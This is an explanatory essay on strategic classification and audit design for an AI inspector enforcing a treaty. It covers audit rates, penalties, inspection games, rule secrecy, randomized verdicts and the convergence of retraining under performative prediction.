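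Parties also differ in how much they lose when an audit catches them. A listed company may lose its investors, while a shell company loses little. If editing is free and the inspector audits everyone at 20%, it deters the parties that would lose at least 50 and tolerates faking by the rest. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that deterring only some parties is often optimal, because deterring those with the least to lose can take more audits than it is worth. Some remaining gaming therefore doesn't mean that the audits have failed.

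### Paying parties to comply

Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023) add the option of complying in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*. A party in their model can fake, improve or do nothing, and it never gains by both faking and improving. They find that if the fine is fixed in advance, auditing every passing party at the same rate is best whether the inspector cares about improvement or only about its own results. When a pass is worth the same to everyone, a party prefers improvement to faking if the audit chance is at least the cost of improving divided by the sum of the prize and the fine. For a violator that can comply at a cost of 8, this minimum is 27%, the same as before.

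They also let the inspector spend part of its audit budget on subsidies for improvement, and show that even an inspector that cares only about its own results may want to do this. In the worked example, audits alone can't make a violator comply if complying costs 12. If the inspector pays 3, complying costs the violator 9, and a 30% chance of an audit is enough to make complying the best choice.

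*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) adds another argument for subsidies, which is that audits make mistakes and can punish truthful parties. It also notes that a government or another third party could pay for the subsidies. A treaty body could use them to help a poor state replace its banned equipment, but it would still need some audits to check that the state used the money for this.

### Auditing several kinds of record

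An inspector usually has several kinds of record to check and too few auditors for all of them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, if each party would fake only one kind, the inspector should keep adding effort wherever the next audit deters the most harm, until an extra audit would deter the same amount for every kind. The records with the largest fakes may not be the best place for the next audit. If 30 firms are almost deterred from faking their logs and five are making huge profits from fake staff lists, a small increase in log audits may deter more harm than the same increase in staff audits.

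The problem is harder when a firm has more than one way to cheat. A firm that can hide a banned experiment by faking either its logs or its staff lists will stop only when neither is profitable to fake. If the inspector audits only the logs, the firm will fake the staff lists instead and continue the experiment.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best auditing plan is NP-hard when total auditing has a fixed limit. In their proof, each firm can fake either of two kinds of record and stops only if the chance of detection is at least one half for both. The budget covers k kinds, so the inspector has to choose the k that stop the most firms. If each kind of record is a point in a network and each firm is a link between two points, this is the densest k-subgraph problem, a well-known hard problem of finding the k points with the most links among them. A computer can check all of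 the roughly 30 million ways to choose 10 kinds of record from 30, but there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 from 100.

The problem becomes easy again if the inspector pays for each audit instead of working within a fixed limit. Auditing staff lists is worth more when the inspector also audits logs, and fast algorithms can exploit this. A fixed limit interferes with these algorithms because combining two good plans may exceed it. Both results assume that the inspector cares only about stopping fakes. Nobody knows whether the fixed-limit problem stays hard if the inspector also values catching them.

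Most inspectors can ignore this difficulty. When there are only a few kinds of record, a computer can find the exact answer, and the time it takes grows manageably with the number of parties. A treaty that checks power use, chip inventories, logs and staff would have only four kinds of record, which is few enough for this to work.

### Learning how much to audit

An inspector that doesn't know the rents can try different audit rates and observe the results. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that one new party arrives each round and that the inspector observes only its own result for that round, never learning what a deterred party would otherwise have done. They measure the inspector's regret against the best fixed audit plan.

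The rate depends on how the rents are distributed:

- If each party has one kind of record to fake and the rents are spread smoothly, with fewer parties at higher rents, regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T. The inspector needs four times as many rounds to halve its average regret. This also requires it to see its results separately for each kind of record.
- If many parties share the same few rents, regret grows like T^(2/3) even with one kind of record, and halving the average takes eight times as many rounds. The inspector has to find each cluster. Auditing slightly too little loses the whole cluster, and auditing more than necessary wastes money.
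- With m kinds of record and no assumptions about the rents, the guarantee is roughly T^((m+1)/(m+2)). With five kinds, halving the average takes 128 times as many rounds.

Das and colleagues get a √T rate for a different problem, in which the inspector knows the prizes and penalties but not how many parties would honestly qualify at each level. Knowing the incentives makes learning much faster, so an inspector should estimate how much parties gain from a pass and lose from a penalty before it starts experimenting. As with the earlier learning methods, an inspector that oversees only a few states sees too few cases for these guarantees to be useful.

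### When audits accuse the innocent

Audits can make mistakes, which is a reason to limit them besides their cost. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, an audit level that catches a faker with probability p also wrongly flags a compliant party with probability αp, where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is 0.1 in the worked example, the line is at 50, and the inspector audits every passing party at the same rate. A detection chance of one third ends faking and wrongly flags 3.3% of compliant parties. Raising that chance to 100% wrongly flags 10% of them and deters nobody new. If α were 0.5, compliant parties would do better not to seek a pass once the detection chance exceeded two thirds, because their expected loss would be more than the 10 that a pass is worth. Accuracy and overall welfare are therefore highest when the inspector audits just enough to stop faking, as long as deterring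 the fakers is worth the mistakes.

The inspector should set the audit chance slightly above the level at which parties are indifferent between honesty and lying. In an example from Das and colleagues, parties with a choice between two levels of benefit are honest when the audit chance is above 25% and lie when it is below. At exactly 25% they are indifferent, and if they all lie, the inspector's payoff is 0.25. A slightly higher chance raises the payoff to almost 1.9.

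When violations are rare, uniform auditing may do more harm than good, even at the right level. If one party in 20 is a violator, a line at 50 without audits passes violators who make up 1.7% of all parties. Auditing every passing party enough to stop them would wrongly flag about 3.2% of all parties. The plan that concentrates audits on records just above the line stops the same violators and wrongly flags only about 0.4%. So the choice of which parties to audit can matter more than the total amount of auditing.

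### More detection or harsher penalties

Parties respond only to the product p × Δ, so an inspector can audit less and penalize more. In the worked example with free editing, a one-third chance of detection with a fine of 20 deters as well as a 10% chance with a fine of 90. Das and colleagues prove that when the penalty rises, the audit rate can fall in proportion without changing how parties behave. As examples of real penalties, they cite China's export-control authority, which fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, and Virginia, which charges drivers who evade a toll the toll plus a fee of up to $100. In their model, raising penalties never does harm because audits never accuse anyone wrongly.

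The two mixes differ when compliant parties can be falsely accused. If α is 0.1, 3.3% of compliant parties lose 30 each under the fine of 20, and 1% lose 100 each under the fine of 90. The average loss is 1 in both cases. But if harm grows faster than the loss, as when a large enough fine closes a firm, the larger fine is worse, and it does more than three times as much harm if harm is proportional to the square of the loss.

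Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an inspector that doesn't bear the harm of penalizing compliant parties will choose the harshest penalty it can and audit as little as possible, because this saves money and flags fewer compliant parties. An inspector that counts the harm will audit more and punish less. Under their assumptions, its best penalty doesn't depend on how profitable faking is, so if faking becomes more profitable, it should raise only the chance of detection. Treaty members should therefore be wary of an inspector that asks for harsher sanctions in exchange for fewer visits, since it doesn't bear the harm when sanctions fall on a compliant state.

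### Announcing a random plan

A published audit rate deters parties only if the inspector keeps to it. Suppose an audit costs the inspector 3 and always catches a violation in time to prevent the harm, while an undetected violation loses the inspector 30. A violation is worth 10 to a state, which loses 30 if caught, as before. If the state were certain to comply, the inspector would skip the audit to save the 3, but the state would violate if the inspector never audited.

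When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The inspector audits with probability one third, so that the state gains nothing on average by violating, and the state violates with probability one tenth, so that the inspector gains nothing on average by skipping audits. The inspector's average loss is 3. If the inspector publicly commits to auditing just over a third of the time, the state's best choice is to comply, and the inspector's average loss falls to about 1. The inspector audits almost equally often in both cases, so its loss falls because the state no longer violates.

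Game theorists call these situations inspection games. In the early 1960s, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied how to spread a limited number of arms-control inspections over time. A few years later, Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can gain by announcing its random plan first. Rudolf Avenhaus and Bernhard von Stengel later developed the theory and its use in nuclear safeguards. These games usually involve one inspector and one inspected party, so they fit a treaty better than models of large populations do. But they usually take the rules and the possible violations as given, whereas in strategic classification the inspector's scoring rule determines which fakes are worth making.

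A small version of Dresher's problem shows why the inspector's plan has to be random. Suppose the inspector has one visit over two years, and the state knows whether it has been used. If the inspector always visits in the first year, the state can safely violate in the second, and if the inspector always waits, the state can safely violate in the first. If missing a violation is as bad for the inspector as catching one is good, its best plan is to visit in the first year with probability one third. The state then does equally well by violating at once or by waiting and violating only if the visit has been used, and it does worse than against either fixed plan.

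The inspector also has to convince the state that it will follow the plan. A lottery that both sides can check would do this, and would also show the state that nobody had singled it out for political reasons.

Nuclear safeguards also have to allow for measurement error. A plant's measured stock of plutonium never matches its accounts exactly, so the inspector has to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. Suppose the measurement has a standard error of 4 kg and a state removes 8 kg. If the inspector sets the alarm to go off by mistake 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of catching the removal. Cutting false alarms to 1% lowers that chance to 37%. An inspector that compares a data centre's power use with its declared training runs would face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed violations.

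A random plan covers only sites that the inspector knows about. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors look for secret facilities by investigating suspect sites, relying partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, make these investigations politically easier. The chance of detecting a secret site therefore depends on spies, satellites and diplomacy, and neither the inspector nor the state can calculate it well. Baker reports that the strongest widely used system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, and that these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging, but it includes very few cases and would omit any secret programme that succeeded.

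### When nobody can fine the party

A regulator can fine a firm, but a treaty inspector usually cannot fine a state. If a caught state loses only the pass, Δ is 10 in the worked example, and audits can end faking at a line of 50 only if they are certain to detect it. In the plutonium example, even catching 95% of removals would require the inspector to accept a false alarm 36% of the time. With a fine of 20, the inspector would need to catch only a third of removals, which is possible with fewer than 1% false alarms. A cap on penalties therefore leads to more false accusations, unless an alarm leads only to further questions.

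Treaty members could increase a caught state's loss without fining it. If the state also lost the agreement's benefits for the next two years, worth 10 a year, that would equal a fine of 20 for a state that expects the agreement to last. A state that plans to leave soon would lose much less. Members could also ask each state to deposit something valuable in advance, though each state would need to trust whoever held the deposit.

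Even without a penalty, the inspector can combine modest detection with a higher line. With a 37% chance of detection and a Δ of 10, audits reduce the expected gain from a fake by 3.7, so the line can fall from 60 to 56.3. This reduces the burden on compliant parties from 1.25 to 0.5.

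## Deciding how much of the inspector to disclose

The passing lines and audit rates so far assume that every party knows the rule. An inspector could instead keep the rule secret or describe only part of it. If nobody in the worked example suspected that a line existed, a line at 50 would classify every party correctly, and no compliant party would have to reach 60.

### How a secret rule gets out

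Hardt and colleagues argue against secrecy on the grounds that rules leak or can be inferred from verdicts, and their argument clearly applies to credit scoring. Lenders keep their formulas secret partly to prevent gaming, yet the internet is full of advice on raising a credit score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German campaign that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit-scoring algorithm.

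A single passing line is especially easy to find. A party that could submit any record and see the verdict would need seven tries to locate a line between 0 and 100 to within a point, because each verdict halves the range. Parties can also pool their verdicts. If 100 parties from the worked example share their honest scores and results under a secret line at 60, the highest failing score and the lowest passing score will be less than two points apart on average. An AI inspector that weighs thousands of details is much harder to reconstruct, but a party only needs to find one passing record that it can feasibly imitate.

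Hardt and colleagues add that regulation sometimes requires transparency, but they accept that an inspector may sometimes need secrecy to perform well. This is most likely when the score has a ceiling or records can be faked without effort, because the inspector then can't raise the passing score beyond what violators can reach.

### Wrong guesses about a secret line

Suppose the inspector sets the line at 60 and keeps it secret, so the parties act on their best guess. If they believe it is 55, those between 45 and 55 climb to 55 and fail. Those between 55 and 60 think they already pass, so they don't climb, and they fail too. The inspector refuses a quarter of compliant parties. If the parties believe the line is 65, those between 55 and 65 climb to 65 and pass. Compliant parties between 50 and 55 think the line is too far away to reach and don't climb, so the inspector refuses 12.5% of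 compliant parties.

| Line | What parties believe | Violators who pass | Compliant parties who fail | Average spending by compliant parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, published | 60 | 0% | 0% | 1.25 |
| 60, secret | 55 | 0% | 25% | 0.31 |
| 60, secret | 65 | 0% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| 50, secret | there is no line | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 50, leaked | 50 | 33% | 0% | 0 |

Guessing slightly too low is much worse than guessing slightly too high. If the parties believe the line is 59.9, every party that climbs falls just short, and a quarter of compliant parties still fail. If they believe it is 60.1, only 0.25% fail. A party that isn't sure should therefore aim above its best guess. The 100 parties that pooled their verdicts could aim for the lowest score known to have passed, which would be about 0.8 points too high on average. About 2% of compliant parties would then fail.

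A secret line at 50 makes no errors while nobody suspects it, but a third of violators pass once it leaks. If the inspector puts the chance of a leak at 20%, it expects to misjudge 3.3% of all parties, the same as with a published line at 58, and compliant parties pay nothing. But the inspector knows the error rate of a published line, whereas it may not notice a leak while violators who know the secret line keep passing.

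### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues study an inspector that designs its rule as if everyone will know it and then keeps it secret. Each party sees some past cases with their verdicts, trains its own model on them, and changes its record to satisfy that model. The "price of opacity" is the inspector's error rate when parties respond to their guesses, minus its error rate when they know the rule. In the worked example with a line at 60, this difference is 12.5 percentage points if the parties guess 55 and 6.25 if they guess 65.

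Some parties get a different verdict depending on whether they know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues call these parties the enlargement set, and prove that all of them would pass if they knew the rule and fail if they had to guess it. In this model, secrecy can therefore only cause more parties to fail, so whether it helps the inspector depends on how many of those parties are compliant.

They also prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the published rule's error. Any violator in the set would have passed under the published rule, so that rule misjudges it. If the published rule misjudges 5% of all parties, the violators in the set can be at most 5% of all parties. If secrecy changes the verdicts of more than 10% of all parties, then most of those it shuts out must be compliant.

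The set can be large even when parties guess the rule well, because each party stops where it thinks the line is. In a simulation with normally distributed scores, the parties' models agreed almost perfectly with the real rule after about 30 cases. Yet the price of opacity levelled off at about 30 percentage points, even when parties saw thousands of cases.

Secrecy can also help. Ghalme and colleagues give a simulated population where the price of opacity is negative however many cases the parties see. The same happens in the worked example if the inspector hasn't allowed for gaming. With a published line at 50, it misjudges 16.7% of parties. If it hides that line and the parties guess 45, violators who climb stop at 45 and fail, and the inspector makes no errors. So secrecy tends to hurt an inspector that has already raised its line to allow for gaming, and to help one that hasn't.

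### Loan applicants who have to guess

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a platform where people lend to each other. Each request had six features that an applicant could change, such as the amount requested and the share of available card credit already used. They trained the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues on these data, then simulated applicants who knew the rule, applicants who had to infer it, and applicants who didn't respond at all.

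When applicants knew the rule, the algorithm was about as accurate as an ordinary model on honest data, which got 84% right. When the rule was hidden and each applicant had seen only a few past cases, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower (the "price of opacity"), and the algorithm did as badly as if nobody had responded. With 4,096 cases each, the loss was still about 4 points. Many applicants changed the right features but not by enough to reach the cutoff.

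Applicants who had seen few cases lost the most. The rule refused about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed if they had known the rule. Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers could also simulate applicants who learned only from friends and friends of friends. One would have got the loan with an honest application. But almost all of that applicant's contacts had been refused, so the applicant wrongly concluded that the application needed changing, and the changes led to a refusal.

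The experiment used real loan requests and friendships, but nobody observed an applicant responding to a secret rule. It treated the platform's own risk ratings as the correct answers, so it doesn't show who repaid. The experiment is still a fair warning about treaties, because a state that has seen three verdicts knows less about the rule it faces than any of these applicants did.

Hiding the rule poses no problem in principle if the inspector can predict how parties will guess it. Ghalme and colleagues show that the inspector can then train against those guesses, with the usual guarantees about how many examples it needs. But hiding the rule usually makes the inspector unable to predict the guesses. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers repeated rounds in which parties respond to a weighted average of past rules, where a number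 γ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly old rules fade. Hiding the current rule can multiply the inspector's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

### Disclosing part of the rule

An inspector can also tell the truth but leave things out. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that all parties start with the same beliefs about which rule the inspector uses. The inspector announces a set of rules that must include the real one. The parties rule out all other rules, then choose the record with the best expected result, which is the chance of passing times the prize, minus the cost of changing their record. A lender does something like this when it announces that it ignores collateral.

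Suppose a treaty has fixed the line at 55, and the parties think that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 52 to 61. The inspector has three options:

- If it says nothing, every party above 51 climbs to 61. Compliant parties between 50 and 51 stay put and fail, which is 2.5% of compliant parties.
- If it announces 55, violators between 45 and 50 climb to the line and pass, which is a sixth of violators.
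- If it announces only that the line is no higher than 60, every party above 50 climbs to 60 and every violator stays put. The inspector judges everyone correctly.

The third option works because parties climb to 60 when 55 would have been enough. If the inspector could move the line, publishing a line at 60 would get the same result without relying on guesses about what parties believe.

In other cases, no published line works as well as a secret one. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which scores have a ceiling. Rescaled to 0–100, the scores are spread evenly, parties at 95 and above are compliant, and passing is worth a climb of up to 50 points. Even if the inspector publishes a line of 100, every violator above 50 can reach it, so the inspector misjudges 45% of parties. Now suppose the line is 100 but the inspector doesn't disclose it, and the parties think there is a 90% chance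 that it is 90. Violators who score between 45 and 90 climb to 90 and fail. Violators who already score between 90 and 95 don't think the remaining 10% chance is worth the climb to 100, but compliant parties do because they are closer. The inspector therefore judges everyone correctly. This is unlikely to last, because once the violators at 90 have failed, nobody will think that the line is 90.

Full disclosure is the best policy for an inspector that mainly wants to avoid refusing compliant parties. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a single score when the inspector's line is at or above the true standard. A party that knows the line and still fails does so because even a certain pass isn't worth more to it than the effort of reaching the line, and an uncertain pass can't make that effort more attractive. By the same reasoning, disclosing nothing never lets more violators through than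 publishing the line. A treaty inspector that regards false accusations as the worse error should therefore publish. In the worked example, an inspector with its line at 60 gives up nothing by publishing.

These results assume the inspector knows what parties believe. Even then, finding the best announcement is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method when parties think all the candidate lines are equally likely.

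### Preparing for the worst

Cautious parties may prepare for every rule the inspector might use instead of weighing how likely each one is. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* studies this case. A regulator limits how vague the inspector may be. Within that limit, the inspector announces a set of rules and privately picks one. A party changes its record only if satisfying all of the announced rules is worthwhile.

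Suppose a firm can fake its chip inventory or its staff list for 6 each, and a pass is worth 10. If the inspector announces that it will check the chip inventory, a violator fakes the inventory. If the inspector announces that it will check one of the two without saying which, faking both costs 12, which is more than a pass is worth. Faking only one also loses on average, because it costs 6 for a half chance of a pass, which is worth 5. Compliant firms with clean records pay nothing.

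This helps an inspector that can run only one of the checks. An inspector that can run both should require both, because otherwise a violator with a clean staff list will pass half of the time. The same limit applies to the paper's simulation, in which the inspector could use only one straight passing line. Accuracy was 88.4% when the inspector published that line, 94.5% when it announced two possible lines, and 99.2% when it announced three. An AI inspector may be able to check all the conditions at once, so it may not benefit from this approach.

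Hiding only the passing threshold achieves less. The paper proves that announcing a range of possible thresholds can't raise the best achievable accuracy, though it can discourage parties from raising their scores to pass. Enlarging the set of possible rules also never lowers the social burden, because a party that wants to be sure of passing must satisfy every rule in the set.

A range could still protect compliant parties that don't respond as the theory predicts. Suppose the inspector in the worked example announces that the line is between 50 and 60 when it is really 50. Cautious parties aim for 60, which no violator can reach. Compliant parties that don't raise their scores pass anyway, though they would fail if the line were 60. But if parties suspect that the inspector always chooses the bottom of its range, the effect is the same as if the line had leaked, and a third of violators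 pass.

Verdicts also gradually undo this kind of secrecy. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose announcing a list of possible fairness rules and hiding which one applies. Parties in their model update their beliefs after each verdict until they identify the real rule. The researchers intend this, because they also prove that full secrecy reduces the number of qualified people who pass.

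### Passing by lottery

An inspector can publish its whole rule and still leave the verdict uncertain. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), the inspector publishes each record's chance of passing. A party changes its record only if a better chance of passing is worth more to it than the money or effort the change takes.

In their simplest example, half of the parties are compliant and have a good record, and half are violators with a bad one. A pass is worth 1, and turning a bad record into a good one costs 0.5. Any fixed rule gets half of the verdicts wrong. If it accepts only good records, for example, all the violators acquire one and pass. If the inspector instead always passes good records and passes bad ones half of the time, a violator gains only 0.5 by faking, which is no more than the cost. Nobody fakes, and the inspector gets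 75% of verdicts right.

In the worked example, each point costs a tenth of the prize, so nobody gains by raising their score if each extra point adds at most 10 percentage points to the chance of passing. The inspector could raise that chance steadily from 0% at a score of 40 to 100% at 50. Every compliant party then passes without spending anything, and violators between 40 and 50 pass half the time on average. A sixth of all violators pass, compared with a third under a published cutoff of 50.

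If the chance of passing rises between 45 and 55 instead, only about 4% of violators pass, but 3% of compliant parties fail by bad luck. Braverman and Garg score a rule by its accuracy minus what compliant parties spend, where a pass is worth 1. This lottery scores 96.4%, compared with 93.75% for a published line at 60. They prove that with a single score and certain common cost functions, at least one of the most efficient rules gives no party a reason to change its record. This may not hold if the inspector gives compliant parties' spending less weight than accuracy.

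Lotteries work better against parties whose records are hard to change. If each point costs 2, the chance of passing can rise twice as fast, for example from 0 at 45 points to 100% at 50. Only a twelfth of violators would then pass.

As with random audits, the inspector has a reason to break its promise. If nobody changes their record, the inspector sees honest scores and knows that everyone below 50 is a violator, so it would do better to refuse them all. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery that beats all fixed rules gives the inspector this incentive. If parties expect the inspector to break its promise, they will raise their scores again. The law may also require the same verdict for the same record. Each party must also get only one draw, or it can keep trying until it passes, as with reworded reports.

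### Blurred measurements

Random errors in what the inspector sees can have the same effect. Braverman and Garg suppose that the inspector applies a fixed cutoff to a noisy measurement of each party's score. A party can raise its score but can't control the error, so a higher score makes a pass more likely without guaranteeing it, and each added point is worth less.

In the worked example, a normally distributed measurement error with a standard deviation of 4 points is just enough to make climbing unprofitable. With a line at 50, the inspector wrongly passes about 5% of violators and wrongly refuses 4% of compliant parties. It misjudges 4.7% of all parties, compared with 16.7% when it measures scores exactly and publishes the same line.

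The blur is most useful when some parties find it harder to change their records than others. Braverman and Garg construct a case with two equally qualified groups that differ in this way. When the inspector publishes the single line that maximises its overall accuracy, it judges the smaller group less accurately, whether that group finds changes harder or easier. Blurring the measurements enough to stop both groups from changing their records makes the inspector equally accurate for both, and in some cases also raises its overall accuracy.

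When half of the parties in the worked example pay 2 per point, a line at 60 refuses 12.5% of the compliant parties in that half and none in the other. With the blurred measurement and a line at 50, the inspector refuses 4% of compliant parties in each half, and nobody spends anything. But it misjudges 4.7% of all parties instead of 3.1%. The change helps compliant parties with high costs and hurts some with low costs.

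Braverman and Garg think blurring is easier to promise than a lottery, because an inspector can't be tempted to use information it doesn't have. The warhead scheme already blurs its measurements to protect secrets. Like a lottery, the blur deters gaming only if each party gets one try and can't see the error before it commits to a record.

### When treaty parties must examine the inspector first

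None of these models includes a party that can refuse to be judged until it has seen the rule, but a state can refuse and has good reasons to. A secret passing line looks much like a back door to a state that is worried about them. If a rival helped to build the inspector, the rival may know the line while the state has to guess. In the worked example with a line at 60, all of the rival's compliant facilities would pass, and a quarter of the state's compliant facilities could fail because the state guessed 55.

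Once every state has examined the inspector, no state has to guess, and the price of opacity disappears for states. The inspector also loses anything it would have gained from their mistaken beliefs, so it has to choose its line as if it had published it. In the worked example, that means 60, or a lower line backed by audits. A state will probably pass on what it learns to its own firms. But a state with few AI experts may examine the inspector without understanding it, which would leave its firms in the same position as Prosper's badly connected applicants. The inspector should therefore publish the line and explain it in plain language, even if every government has had access to the model.

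Even if the states examine the inspector fully, they cannot know what has not been decided yet, such as the result of a lottery. The inspector can also keep its audit timetable private. Suppose the states examine ten copies of the inspector, with passing lines at 41, 42 and so on up to 50, and agree to choose one copy at random after each party has submitted its records. Every compliant party passes. Violators scoring between 40 and 50 raise their scores by less than a point to reach the next possible line, and about 18% of violators pass, almost as few as with a smooth lottery. The draw has to come from outside the inspector, because otherwise a state with a copy could run it and learn the result in advance. Both sides could contribute to the random number so that neither controls it.

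States also need to know that the model in use is the one they examined. Sealing the network, as in the warhead scheme, would assure them of this. But a sealed network can't learn from new records, and the states would have to examine it again after any retraining.

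## Retraining on records the inspector has influenced

A sealed network can't be retrained, but most people who run machine-learning models retrain them as new data arrive, which is the usual remedy when data drift away from what a model learned. Retraining poses an unusual problem for an inspector, because the parties shaped the new records to satisfy its previous version. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining still converges to one model, and how good that model is.

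### Refitting the passing line

Suppose the inspector in the worked example starts with a published line at 50. After each round, it learns every party's true status and moves the line to the whole number that would have misjudged the fewest of that round's records. If several lines tie, it keeps the current one.

In the first round, every party that climbed is a violator showing a score of exactly 50. A line at 51 would have refused all of them, and its only mistakes would have been the compliant parties between 50 and 51, who make up 1.3% of all parties. The inspector therefore moves to 51. But violators above 41 now climb to 51, and the inspector misjudges 15% of parties instead of 1.3%. The same thing happens in the next few rounds:

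| Current line | Violators who pass | All parties misjudged | Forecast error of a line one point higher, from current records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| 51 | 30% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| 52 | 27% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| 53 | 23% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 54 | 20% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| 55 | 17% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| 56 | 13% | 6.7% | 8.8% |

The cutoff stops rising at 56. By then, compliant parties also have to raise their scores to pass, and they make up slightly more than half of the parties scoring exactly 56. Refusing everyone at that score looks worse to the inspector than passing them all, so 13% of violators keep passing.

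A line at 60 would stop every violator, but the inspector can't see this in the records it collected with the line at 56. In those records, 12.5% of all parties are compliant and show less than 60, so a line at 60 seems to misjudge that share, almost twice the current error. Those parties show less than 60 only because the line is at 56, and they would climb to 60 if the line were there.

The result also depends on where the inspector starts and how it breaks ties. An inspector that starts at any line from 56 to 60 keeps it. If it starts at 65, compliant parties below 55 don't raise their scores to reach the line, so a line at 50 separates the records perfectly. The inspector drops to 50 and then climbs to 56. With the line at 56, nobody shows a score between 46 and 56, so every line in that range does equally well on the current records. An inspector that chose the lowest of them would drop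 to 46, return to 50 and repeat the climb forever.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that its own deployment produced:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A performatively stable model, θ_PS, has the lowest loss when the inspector compares all models on the same data, D(θ_PS), which θ_PS itself produces. The performatively optimal model minimises the performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce. In the worked example, every whole-number line from 56 to 60 is stable, but only the line at 60 is optimal.

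Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* traces the idea of a stable prediction to economists who worried that publishing a forecast would change the economy and make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it. Suppose an inspector publishes a forecast of the share of firms that will break the rules, and firms violate less when the forecast is high because they expect more audits. If the actual share is 30% minus half the forecast, a forecast of 30% leads to an actual share of 15%, but a forecast of 20% comes true.

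Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a stable model can differ from an optimal one. A feature X is +1 or −1 with equal chances, and the outcome Y is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX and pays the squared error. The number ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The stable and optimal models are

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) and θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Let X be +1 for firms with past violations, and let Y be 1 if a firm violates this year. Suppose a high-risk rating scares off investors, which leads the firm to cut corners, and let μ and ε both be 0.2. If ratings had no effect, the best model would predict a 70% chance of violation for firms with past violations. Once the inspector deploys that model, 74% of those firms violate. After retraining on the new records, the model predicts 74%, and the share that violate rises to 74.8%. With repeated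 retraining, the prediction converges to 75%, which matches the share that violate.

The optimal model predicts 83% for these firms, though only 77% of them violate. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because extreme ratings push firms towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. A model can predict better under current conditions, which they call learning, or it can change the conditions, which they call steering. The line at 60 in the worked example is useful steering, because it makes violators give up. The optimal model for the coin reduces its error partly by causing violations, so an inspector shouldn't treat low performative risk as its only goal.

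### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues call the exact version of retraining repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the inspector finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t).

They prove that this converges under three conditions:

- Sensitivity. The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the average distance that data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other, when the points travel as efficiently as possible. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if this distance is at most ε times the distance between the two models.
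- Strong convexity. As a function of the model, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and its slope increases by at least γ for each unit that the model moves.
- Joint smoothness. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when either the model or the data point moves by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For a squared error such as (Y − θ)², β equals γ, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1. If ε is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

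The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′. Write G(θ) and G(θ′) for the models that retraining produces from each.

1. By sensitivity, the data from the two models are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart.
2. By smoothness, replacing one set of data with the other changes the slope of the average loss, at any given model, by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
3. G(θ′) minimises the loss on the data from θ′, so the slope there is zero on those data. On the data from θ, the slope at the same model is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
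4. By strong convexity, a model where the slope is s lies within s/γ of the minimum. On the data from θ the minimum is G(θ), so ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining from any two different models produces two models that are closer together. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, retraining therefore leaves exactly one model unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to that model from any starting point.

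These conditions assume that the inspector sees the whole distribution each round. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below γ/(2β), and the number of records per round grows with 1/(εδ)^m, where δ is how close to the stable model the inspector wants to get and m is how many numbers each record contains. With nine features and an outcome, halving δ takes about a thousand times as many records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work in which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove convergence even when the inspector adjusts its model slightly after every record. The number of records needed then doubles each time the inspector halves the expected squared distance to the stable model. An inspector that collects more records between updates needs fewer updates but more records in total, which would suit a treaty whose members have to approve every new version.

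### Removing one condition at a time

Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. Perdomo and colleagues give a small example for each:

- Without strong convexity, let the loss be βYθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let deploying θ produce Y = εθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so retraining always jumps to one end of the range. From θ = 0.1, Y is slightly positive and the best reply is −1. Y then becomes negative and the best reply is 1. The model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.
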